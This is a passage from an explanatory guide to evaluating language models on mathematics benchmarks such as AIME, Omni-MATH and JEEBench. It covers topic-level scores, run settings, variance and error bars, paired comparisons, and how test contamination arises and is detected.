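| Topic | GPT-4o, Omni-MATH | o1-mini, Omni-MATH | All models, MathArena | GPT-5, MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 36.1% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
| Number theory | 25.8% | 61.7% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
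| Geometry | 21.6% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 81.1% |
| Discrete mathematics (Omni-MATH) or combinatorics (MathArena) | 15.7% | 37.7% | 48.8% | 91.3% |

The last row combines two categories that only partly match. The instructions for labeling Omni-MATH gave "Applied Mathematics -> Probability -> Combinations" as a sample label, so some counting problems are probably classified under applied mathematics, where o1-mini scored 60.5%. Balunovic and colleagues put non-standard and word-based problems under combinatorics, so their category includes problems that are hard for other reasons.

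Gao and colleagues suggest that models do badly on discrete mathematics because training data contains less of it than of algebra or calculus, but they did not examine any model's training data. Harder problems alone are unlikely to explain the low scores. o1-mini scored 37.7% on discrete mathematics, lower than its score at any difficulty level from 1 to 9, so it should have scored higher even if every discrete mathematics problem were level 9.

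A related experiment fits the hypothesis poorly. Gao and colleagues put four worked examples before each problem and measured how GPT-4o's accuracy changed with the topic of the examples. On discrete mathematics problems, accuracy was about 24% higher with examples from algebra or applied mathematics than with examples from discrete mathematics. If GPT-4o mainly lacked exposure to discrete mathematics, examples from that topic should have helped most. This is weak evidence, though, because four examples in a prompt are very different from years of material in a training set.

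Balunovic and colleagues attribute their results to combinatorics and geometry usually requiring more creativity. They add that models lack spatial intuition in geometry and get most of their correct answers there by setting up coordinates and calculating. They base this on looking at the models' solutions, but they give no count of how often each approach appeared, and "creativity" is hard to test.

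The scores support the observation that geometry is a relative weakness of the stronger models. GPT-4o scored 10.5% on geometry and 0% on combinatorics, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.9% on geometry and 52.6% on combinatorics. But GPT-5 scored 10 points higher on combinatorics than on geometry. Coordinates give weaker models a routine way to solve the simpler geometry problems, while combinatorics has no equally general method.

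The gap between a model's scores in different topics also depends on how hard the problems are, so a test with only easy problems can hide a weakness. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) introduced OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems split into an easy and a hard part. In English, o3-mini at its high setting scored 49.5% in number theory and 17.0% in combinatorics on the hard part, compared with 97.1% and 89.2% on the easy part.

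The choice of judge can also change topic scores on Omni-MATH. When Omni-Judge rather than GPT-5 mini graded the same answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.2 points lower in algebra but only 1.9 points lower in discrete mathematics, which narrowed the gap between the two topics by more than four points. With the same change of judge, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 11.7 points lower in calculus and 2.8 points lower in geometry.

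*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* found in 2025 that all the models it tested did worse on Omni-MATH's discrete mathematics and geometry problems than on its other topics. The weakness therefore appears across different models, problem sets and ways of labeling, and is better established than any explanation for it.

### Which set to use for which question

| Question | Best choice | Caution |
|---|---|---|
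| How well does a model handle school contest problems? | The latest AIME | The early questions no longer separate strong models |
| Can it do the calculus and coordinate geometry expected of engineering students? | JEEBench, mathematics only | 236 questions, with partial credit on some |
| How does it do on a mixed science entrance exam? | All of JEEBench | Less than half of the questions are mathematics |
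| Which topics is it weakest in? | Omni-MATH | Use the same judge throughout and compare problems at similar levels |
| At what difficulty does it begin to fail? | Omni-MATH, levels 1 to 5 | Combine the higher levels into broad bands |
| Can it write a correct proof? | None of the three | Use an olympiad with human marking |

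## Running and marking a fair comparison

Two testers can run the same model on the same 30 problems and get scores ten points apart because they used different settings, and both scores can be correct for those settings. For a fair comparison, a tester has to fix the settings before the first run, mark every model the same way and report a margin of error that fits the question the comparison is meant to answer.

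### What to write down first

The UK AI Security Institute's AIME 2026 test, part of the Inspect Evals collection, is a useful example because anyone can repeat the published run.

| Setting | In the published run |
|---|---|
| Problems | All 30 from the 2026 AIME I and II, in a named public file |
| Marking | Numeric comparison, after removing the box around the answer |
| Software | Version 1-A of the test |
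| Attempts | One per problem, judging by the standard errors |
| Reasoning effort, token limit, temperature | Not in the command, so the defaults apply |
| Uncertainty | Standard error beside each score |

A tester should set options such as temperature explicitly, even when the chosen value is the current default, because defaults can change and a later rerun could use different settings. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2024* shows how to set the temperature on the command line. It also shows how to limit a run to ten problems, which is useful for a trial, but those ten will be mostly easy ones if the file follows the order of the exam.

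### Prompt, effort, length and tools

Every model should get the same instruction about how to present its answer. Testers who run open models themselves also have to apply the chat template, the hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares results when the question is given with a mathematics prompt inside the template, in the template alone, and with neither. Models tuned to follow instructions did best with both the prompt and the template, and lost accuracy without the template.

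Reasoning effort often matters more than the choice of model. On AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues measured 61.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort, 84.2% at medium and 91.7% at high. The older o3-mini rose from 48.3% at low effort to 86.7% at high, so o3-mini at high effort beat o4-mini at medium.

Token counts show whether an effort setting worked. In the Vals AI table, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 1,300 tokens per problem without extended reasoning and 17,700 with it, and its score rose from 76.88% to 95.42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also appears twice, but both versions used about 17,000 tokens and scored about 50%, so the setting apparently did very little.

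The token limit has to leave room for the longest useful solution. Hochlehnert and colleagues list published AIME 2024 results with limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and in their own tests lower limits reduced accuracy. A truncated response typically stops mid-argument, at or near the limit, without a final answer. It should still count as wrong, because dropping such responses would remove mostly hard problems and raise the score. It is better to raise the limit for every model and report how many responses still reach it.

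Scores with code execution need a separate column, because AIME is much easier for a model that can run programs. Balunovic and colleagues let models run code only for problems from Project Euler, a site whose problems usually require programming, with at most 20 executions per problem. Any tool calls will appear in the response log. Web search adds another problem, since a model may find the published solution.

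### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, it always chooses the most probable one. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine small models, scores on three mathematics sets changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, changed scores by up to 8 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make repeated runs agree, because this can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right on each question is spread evenly from one third to 1. With ordinary sampling it averages 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question above one half right and every question below one half wrong. Its score rises to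 75%, although the model is the same.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature for each model, while Balunovic and colleagues use the developer's recommended settings. The developer's settings are safer, because trying several temperatures on the test and keeping the best score inflates the result, especially for the model given the most tries. Anyone who tunes should use an earlier year's exam.

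Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee a repeatable score. Computers round the numbers they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many problems the software handles at once. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, a model's top choices for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another, they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and the two responses diverged.

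Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024 at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across these combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which are much more precise, the standard deviation was zero, but memory use and running time doubled.

### How much scores vary between runs

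Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that initializes the random choices. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent attempts at 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, and the largest in their table of AIME results is 8.9.

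Averaging several runs divides the standard deviation of the score by the square root of the number of runs. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. An average of four runs would have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and an average of ten would have 1.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a set this small.

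This was enough to change conclusions about training methods. The developers of the Open-RS models, which start from that DeepSeek model, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics sets. In the ten-run retest, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, no clear improvement on the DeepSeek model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, which starts from the same model, scored 37.0%. That lead is about three times its standard error, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it.

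The effect of hardware is harder to assess. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary sampling and found a standard deviation between configurations of only 1.7 points with 16 runs per configuration, and 0.4 with 64. They attribute most of this variation to rounding. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points for single runs of that 7-billion-parameter model. Averaging 16 runs would by itself reduce that to about 1.6, so random variation from sampling could explain nearly all of the 1.7.

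Other work supports using more than a few runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* used 50 runs on AIME 2025 and warns that two sets of five runs can give different results. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) calculates that a tester needs at least nine runs to show that a model's scores vary too much for a reliable comparison, and it used 30. Scores vary less on larger test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centered models, ran each benchmark three times and found that almost 90% of results varied by less than a point. The most variable benchmark, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions.

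### Extracting answers and reading the failures

Test collections differ in how they collect and mark even whole-number answers. For the 2026 AIME, Inspect Evals compares numbers, while EvalScope, another collection, uses a model judge, which can make errors. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2025* asks for a final line beginning with "ANSWER:" and requires an exact match.

A model that ignores the requested format can lose many points without making a mathematical mistake. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a model that reasons in Greek, identical except for the random seed. Two of the models left out the requested answer line in 10% and 3% of responses and averaged about 76% on the tests. The third left it out in 41% and averaged 68.7%. Missing answer lines could explain at least part of that gap, so the scores alone don't show that the third model reasoned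 less well.

Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two testing programs on AIME 2024 by running two models three times each. The first model scored 26.6% with both programs. The second scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other, a difference of little more than one problem. This difference could be due to chance, but one that size can still reverse a close ranking.

Balunovic and colleagues check marking with a review screen that highlights very short responses, parser errors, and responses that contain the right answer somewhere other than where the parser found an answer. They also use a Gemini model to judge each final answer, and a person looks at every case in which its judgment differs from the parser's result.

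| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model ran out of tokens | The response stops at or near the limit | Raise the limit for every model and rerun |
| The provider cut responses short | Many responses end early, well below the limit | Try another provider |
| The parser missed a correct answer | The reference answer appears in a response that scored zero | Fix the parser and mark every model again |
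| The model ignored the format | There is no box or answer line | Report how often this happened |
| The effort setting had no effect | Token counts hardly change | Check the request and rerun |
| A tool was on by mistake | The log contains tool calls | Rerun without it |

Corrections have to apply to every model, because a tester who reads only a favored model's failures will fix only the errors that lowered that model's score.

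### Different scores from the same responses

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of four problems. A separate scoring program, which doesn't know the reference answers, then chooses one attempt per problem.

| Reference | Five final answers | Right | Majority vote | Scorer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70, 70, 12, 70, 85 | 3 | 70 | 70 |
| 113 | 113, 45, 113, 902, 7 | 2 | 113 | 113 |
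| 82 | 64, 64, 82, 64, 31 | 1 | 64 | 82 |
| 510 | 17, 300, 510, 17, 88 | 1 | 17 | 17 |

Seven of the 20 attempts are right, so pass@1 is 35%. The vote is right on two of the four problems, so it scores 50%. The scorer's choice is right on three, so the best-of-5 score is 75%. Every problem has at least one right attempt, so pass@5 is 100%. A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures for the same 20 responses.

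Voting raises the score on the second problem, where the wrong answers are scattered, and lowers it on the third, where the same wrong answer repeats. Best-of-n results depend on the scorer as well as the model.

Testers can also estimate pass@k for a smaller k from the same attempts. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts with no right answer. If one of five attempts is right, six of the ten possible pairs exclude it, so pass@2 is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) computes pass@k this way on AIME problems and takes its majority vote from the same 16 attempts. Before voting, it groups answers that a program judges equivalent, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

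Letting a model choose among several attempts can greatly raise its score. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Balunovic and colleagues had models generate 32 proofs per answer and choose one through a knockout tournament. GPT-5 scored 38%. After reading some of the unselected proofs, one of the human markers estimated that models would have scored below 10% without the selection.

### An error bar for one score

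For a score $p$ based on $N$ independent right-or-wrong answers, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value. Balunovic and colleagues use this formula. GPT-5's 95.0% on AIME 2025 comes from 30 problems with four attempts each, or 120 answers, so the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{120}} \approx 0.039$$

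or 3.9 points. This treats repeated attempts as independent, but a model that has failed a problem once is more likely to fail it again.

The margin depends on what the score is meant to describe. If it describes how well GPT-5 does on these 30 problems, the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between its attempts, and more attempts can shrink the margin almost to zero. Estimating how it would do on another AIME adds uncertainty from the choice of problems. With $N=30$, the formula gives a margin of 7.8 points for a single attempt at each problem. Four attempts don't reduce it if the model always gets the same result on a given problem.

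Most models fall in between. Miller recommends averaging the attempts on each problem, then calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages. If GPT-5's six wrong answers fell on six different problems, this method would give a margin of 3.6 points. If the model missed one problem four times and another twice, the margin would be 7.2 points. The score is 95.0% in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each problem to know which margin applies.

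Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this effect with 16 models on 99 programming problems, five attempts each. Pooling all the attempts gave margins of error about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin for new problems by only 14%. The temperature was 0.3, lower than usual for reasoning models, so repetition may help more on AIME.

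The simple formula also fails near the top of the scale. A margin of 7.8 points around 95% extends past 100%, and a perfect score gets a margin of zero. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small sets. With one attempt per problem, the Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100% for a score of 30 out of 30, and from 83.3% to 99.4% for 29 out of 30.

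The next table compares the three sets at a score of 60%, with one attempt per problem.

| Set | Problems | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | ± 17.5 points |
| JEEBench, mathematics only | 236 | At most ± 6.3 points |
| Omni-MATH | 4,428 | ± 1.4 points |

The JEEBench figure is an upper limit because partial credit makes scores vary less than all-or-nothing marking does. The small margin on Omni-MATH covers only the choice of problems and random variation between attempts, and a biased judge can move the score by much more than 1.4 points.

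Translations of the same problem, such as the English and Hindi versions in mmJEE-Eval, don't provide independent results, so the tester should group them before calculating the standard error. Miller found that without this grouping, the standard error on a multilingual set of school problems came out as 0.86 points instead of 1.62.

Error bars don't account for mistakes in the settings. Inspect Evals gives standard errors of 7.9 and 9.1 points for GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano on AIME 2026. The 37-point gap between the models' scores is about three times its standard error, so chance is an even less likely explanation than the default settings.

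### Comparing two models on the same problems

Two models that take the same test get the same easy and hard problems, so a paired comparison can look only at the problems on which their results differ. Suppose model A solves 29 of 30 problems, and model B solves 27 of those 29 and no others. The comparison then uses only the two problems that A solved and B didn't.

If the models were equally good, B would have been just as likely as A to be the one that solved each of those two problems. There are four equally likely outcomes: A solves both, B solves both, or each solves one, which can happen in two ways. Two of the four outcomes have a gap of two problems, so the p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good models, is 0.5. A lead of 6.7 points on AIME can therefore be almost no evidence that A is better.

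If the models differ on five problems, all in A's favor, the p-value is $2/2^5 = 0.0625$; with six, it is $2/2^6 = 0.031$. A therefore has to solve at least six problems that B misses to pass the usual 5% threshold. Two models that each solve 25 or more of the 30 problems in a single attempt can never differ significantly, because each misses at most five.

If each model attempts every problem several times, the tester can compare the models' average scores on each problem. A paired permutation test swaps the two models' results on a random selection of problems, recalculates the overall gap and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. When the models' results differ on only a few problems, a program can try every combination of swaps. *KACE* (2026) did this on the 30 AIME 2025 problems for a method of choosing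 what extra information to give a model. The method scored higher than every alternative tested, but the paper claims only that ranking, not statistical significance.

Balunovic and colleagues swap single answers instead of whole problems. Suppose model A solves two problems in all four attempts, model B fails them every time, and the two match on every other problem. Swapping single answers gives eight differences in A's favor and a p-value of 0.008, while swapping whole problems gives a p-value of 0.5. The first result is good evidence that A is better on those two problems, but weak evidence that A will do better on next year's exam.

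Each model gets a range of ranks from the test. The top of the range is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and the bottom is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. On AIME 2025, none of the other 50 models was significantly better than GPT-5 and 42 were significantly worse, so its range is 1 to 9. GPT-5-mini, at 87.5%, has a range of 4 to 22. Because the test swaps single answers, ranges meant to predict ranks on another AIME would be wider.

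Larger effects can show up on a few dozen problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares a base model, a version trained with reinforcement learning and a variant called RL-REPLACE on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 16 attempts at each. RL-REPLACE did better than the base model on 26 problems and worse on 4, a split that would almost never occur between equally good models. It did better than the reinforcement-learning version on 11 and worse on 13, as would be expected by chance.

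For testers who don't want to write this analysis themselves, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired comparisons and repeated attempts and reads the output of common testing programs.

### How many problems a comparison needs

Before running a test, it is worth checking whether it could detect the expected difference. Suppose that two models' true accuracies are 90% and 95%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. If each model answers its own independent set of problems once, the number of problems per model is

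$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.05)}{(0.95-0.90)^2} \approx 430$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 430 problems is more than 14 years of papers.

Giving both models the same problems reduces the number of problems needed, by an amount that depends on how often both models fail on the same problem. If the weaker model solves nothing that the stronger one misses, about 150 problems are enough. If the weaker model alone solves 2% of all the problems, the number rises to about 275. Running several attempts per problem can reduce these figures further, but only by reducing the random variation between attempts at the same problem.

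Omni-MATH allows much finer comparisons because it has 4,428 problems. When two models score near 60%, even an unpaired test on the full set has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points, provided that the judge treats both models alike. The practical way to make AIME comparisons finer is to add other contests of the same kind. When Balunovic and colleagues combined AIME 2025 with three other contests, for 130 problems in total, GPT-5's range of ranks narrowed from 1–9 to 1–4.

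## How test problems reach a model, and how to look for traces

A score can be too high because the model had already learned some of the answers. Using more problems and more attempts narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct this. Test problems can reach a model in several ways, some of which a text search or a memory test can't detect.

### Web pages and practice problems

A language model gets most of its early training from web pages, where contest solutions are easy to find. Project Numina's *AoPS* collects 80,661 contest problems with solutions from the Art of Problem Solving wiki and forums, including AIME problems. Omni-MATH took 1,186 of its problems from the same wiki and forums, so the two sets probably overlap. Developers can collect such pages unintentionally, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that removing them from a large web crawl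 is notoriously difficult.

Old contests also supply practice problems for reinforcement learning. One public example is the training set for DeepScaleR, a small model that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested. FriendliAI's *DeepScaleR Overview*, a hosting company's copy of the model's description, lists four sources for the set's roughly 40,000 problems with answers: AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, AMC problems from before 2023, Omni-MATH, and the Still dataset. The AIME contests from those years contain 960 problems, which is at most about 2% of the set. Omni-MATH can make up at most about 11%.

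An Omni-MATH score for DeepScaleR, or for any other model trained on this set, therefore measures performance on problems used in training. The listed AIME years do not include 2024. Other developers reuse the set, and a model's description may name DeepScaleR but not Omni-MATH, so a tester has to look up what each named training set contains.

### Worked solutions from a stronger model

Practice questions and worked solutions affect a model differently. Reinforcement learning on practice questions never shows the model a solution. If all its attempts at a question are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A worked solution shows the model every step, even for a problem it could not have solved.

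Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They took six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and included a random half of each benchmark's questions in a model's training data. To get worked solutions, they had a stronger model, QwQ-32B, try each question up to 64 times and kept a correct solution if it found one. They added three copies of each question and solution to 10,000 clean examples.

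| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean worked solutions | 23.5% | 38.4% |
| The same, plus solutions to test questions | 32.7% | 47.2% |
| Clean solutions, then clean reinforcement learning | 26.7% | 40.5% |
| Clean solutions, then reinforcement learning that included test questions | 27.9% | 39.7% |
| Solutions to test questions, then clean reinforcement learning | 28.0% | 45.6% |

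Training on worked solutions raised the average score by almost nine points, while reinforcement learning on the test questions made no clear difference. With a Llama model, reinforcement learning added about two points. These runs were short, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would gain by training on the same problems for much longer.

Training data can include worked solutions to test questions even if nobody copied the official ones. This happens when a developer collects old contest questions and asks a stronger model to solve them without first filtering out the test questions.

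### Choosing the best version, and searching during the test

Balunovic and colleagues count choosing a model version by its benchmark score as contamination, and developers can do this almost by accident. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.deepscaler*, part of a public training program, loads DeepScaleR's problems for training and AIME 2024 for validation, or checking progress during training. This is ordinary practice, but it makes AIME 2024 a poor final test if the developer uses those checks to decide which version to keep.

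The effect can be large on a test of 30 problems. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 28.7% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured these figures for a small DeepSeek model. If each version takes the test once, the best score will average about 36%. The extra seven points come from luck, and a test for memorization could not detect them because the model has memorized nothing.

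A model with a search tool can look up solutions published after its training cut-off. Solutions to the 2026 AIME, for example, are online.

### What JEEBench's checks found

Arora and colleagues checked in three ways whether GPT-4's training data contained JEEBench problems. They first searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for 50 randomly chosen physics and chemistry questions and found no long matching passages. This search did not cover mathematics questions, which contain more formulas and are therefore harder to match exactly.

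The second check for JEEBench searched an index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for several popular sites that publish JEE solutions. It found solution pages for 30 questions, 19 in chemistry and 11 in mathematics. GPT-4, working step by step, scored 0.392 on these 30, compared with 0.350 on the whole set. Removing those questions lowered its overall score only to 0.347.

The higher score on the 30 questions isn't a sign of memorization, because chemistry was GPT-4's best subject. Its average scores of 0.468 in chemistry and 0.280 in mathematics predict

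$$\frac{19 \times 0.468 + 11 \times 0.280}{30} \approx 0.399$$

on this mix, slightly more than it actually got.

The count of 30 is a minimum, since Arora and colleagues looked only at some popular sites. It also measures what was available, not what GPT-4 trained on. The index dates from around June 2023, later than the March version of GPT-4 they tested, although earlier crawls may have included the same pages.

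In the third check, GPT-4 was given the beginning of each of the 50 physics and chemistry questions, along with the exam name and year, and asked to write the rest. None of its completions contained details that it could not have predicted, such as particular numbers or the answer options. With zero out of 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Neither this check nor the C4 search covered mathematics, so the only evidence on JEEBench's 236 mathematics questions is the search of solution sites. All three checks concern a 2023 model, and the same pages have had more time to enter the training data of later models.

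### The five-token test on Omni-MATH

Gao and colleagues tested directly whether models had memorized Omni-MATH problems. They joined each problem to its solution, picked several random positions in the text and had the model predict the next five tokens at each one. They counted a problem as contaminated if the predictions matched the original text exactly.

| Model | Contaminated | Contaminated and answered correctly |
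|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-72B | 0.70% | 0.27% |
| NuminaMATH-72B-CoT | 0.56% | 0.34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| GPT-4o | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The highest rate, 0.70%, is 31 of 4,428 problems. Even if Qwen2.5-MATH-72B answered some of them only from memory, this would have added at most about 0.3 points to its score of 36.2%.

NuminaMATH-72B-CoT solved about 60% of its flagged problems but only 28% of the whole set. The low difficulty of the flagged problems is enough to explain this gap without contamination. Their average difficulty was about 2.5, and the model solved 66% of all the problems in the easiest tier.

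The rule for counting a problem seems to have been strict. Contest solutions contain many stock phrases whose next five tokens are easy to guess, so the rates would probably have been much higher if one match had been enough. A strict rule gives few false positives, but it misses problems that a model has only partly memorized.

### Why a model can know an answer without knowing the text

The 2025 AIME problem about number bases has the answer 70. A forum post could restate it by asking for which whole numbers $b$ above 9 the number $b+7$ divides $9b+7$, then find 21 and 49 and add them. A model trained on this post would have seen the whole solution, but a search for the exam's wording would not find the post, and the model might be unable to continue the exam's original text. Wang and colleagues removed overlaps from their clean training data with a common method, searching for shared sequences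 of 13 words or tokens. This post would probably pass that filter too.

Whether a model can finish a question it was trained on also depends on the form of training. Developers who use worked solutions often train the model to predict the solution from the question, as Wang and colleagues did. The model never has to predict the question, so it can learn the solution well and still be unable to finish the question. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward reproducing a question either.

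Reasoning models are harder to test this way because they tend to start solving a question instead of completing its text. Wang and colleagues had to show them the first 80% of each question to get a continuation, and the rest is often easy to guess from that much.

A match on unpredictable text is therefore good evidence that a model has seen a problem, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it hasn't, so the 0.70% on Omni-MATH is best read as a minimum.

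### Ten detectors and what further training did to them

Other detectors look for unusual confidence instead of exact wording. The simplest, called Loss, uses the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of its own answer:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores −0.34, while one with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 scores −0.06. The higher score suggests that the model may have seen the question before.

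Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on the model trained on solutions to half of the test questions. They measured how often a detector scored a random seen question higher than a random unseen one. This measure, AUROC, is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for random guessing. The table gives the average over the six benchmarks before and after a short round of clean reinforcement learning. The last column comes from a separate experiment on four finished reasoning models, described below.

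| Detector | What it measures | Before | After | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question completion | Overlap with the real ending of the question | 52.8% | 52.2% | 50–57% |
| CDD | Similarity between repeated answers | 55.8% | 55.3% | 50–56% |
| Neighbor | Confidence compared with reworded questions | 50.7% | 50.4% | 46–53% |
| LiRA | Confidence divided by a reference model's | 89.1% | 80.1% | 52–66% |
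| Ref | Confidence minus a reference model's | 65.5% | 58.1% | 47–54% |
| Zlib | Confidence, adjusted for how well the answer compresses | 53.4% | 48.1% | 49–53% |
| Min-K% | Confidence in the least likely 20% of tokens | 75.0% | 61.3% | 55–62% |
| Min-K%++ | The same, after standardizing each token | 49.6% | 43.6% | 54–59% |
| Max-K% | Confidence in the most likely 20% of tokens | 69.8% | 52.3% | 51–59% |
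| Loss | Confidence in the whole answer | 75.5% | 61.3% | 55–63% |

Question completion was close to chance from the start, even though the model had trained on three copies of every seen question. The detectors that did work at first, such as Loss and Min-K%, became much weaker after reinforcement learning. LiRA weakened least, but it needs a reference model with similar training data. With more than twice as much reinforcement learning, Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% all fell to about chance.

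Contamination with the test questions still inflated the model's average score, which was 45.6%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compared the model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean model that had the same reinforcement learning, the inflation is 5.0 points.

Reinforcement learning hides the evidence of contamination because it also makes the model more confident on unseen questions, which shrinks the gap that the detectors rely on. Wang and colleagues trace this to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Reinforcement learning lowered the Loss detector's score to 61.3% with clipping, but the score stayed at 73.3% without it. Four more rounds of training on clean worked solutions, which involved no clipping, did not hide the contamination.

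Wang and colleagues contaminated four finished reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, by training them further on only test questions with worked solutions. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 43.3% to 61.7% on AIME 2024, and from 48.4% to 60.1% on average. The detectors found little evidence of contamination because the models' confidence rose about equally on seen and unseen questions. This also suggests that the models learned something general from the solutions, so part of the higher score may be real ability.

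These results come from small open models, and with 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, chance can easily move the AUROC for a single AIME by ten points. LiRA improved on AIME 2024, from 82.0% to 87.8%, although Wang and colleagues say that detection got worse on every benchmark. The average decline is still large enough that finding no traces with these detectors is weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen the test problems.

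Wang and colleagues suggest that developers publish more intermediate versions of their models. That would let outsiders run the detectors on a version from before reinforcement learning, when the evidence is easier to see.

### Qwen models that finish the question

Question completion failed in those experiments, but it worked very well on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose early training data probably included the full text of the problems. Wu and colleagues showed each model the first 60% or 80% of a problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and LiveMathBench is a set released after Qwen2.5.

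| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In one example, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B was given only a phrase asking how many positive integers $n > 1$ meet some condition. It supplied the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and gave the right answer, 7. Many questions could begin with that phrase, so the model must have memorized this one.

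The design is good because it has two controls. Llama shows how often a model without the same memory can guess an ending, and AIME 2025 shows what Qwen does with problems it can't have seen. At 80%, Qwen completed five AIME 2025 problems exactly, so a tester who had run only Qwen on one set might have mistaken guessable endings for memory.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate completion test, in which Qwen2.5 recalled older problem sets well and a small Llama model recalled almost nothing. The evidence that Qwen2.5 was trained on much of MATH and some of AIME 2024 is about as strong as it can be without access to the training data.

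### Why did random rewards help?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) started an argument about how this memory affects test scores. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, but replaced the usual reward with ones that carry little or no information about the right answer. The table shows how many points each reward added.

| Reward given for | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
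|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Nothing, decided by coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

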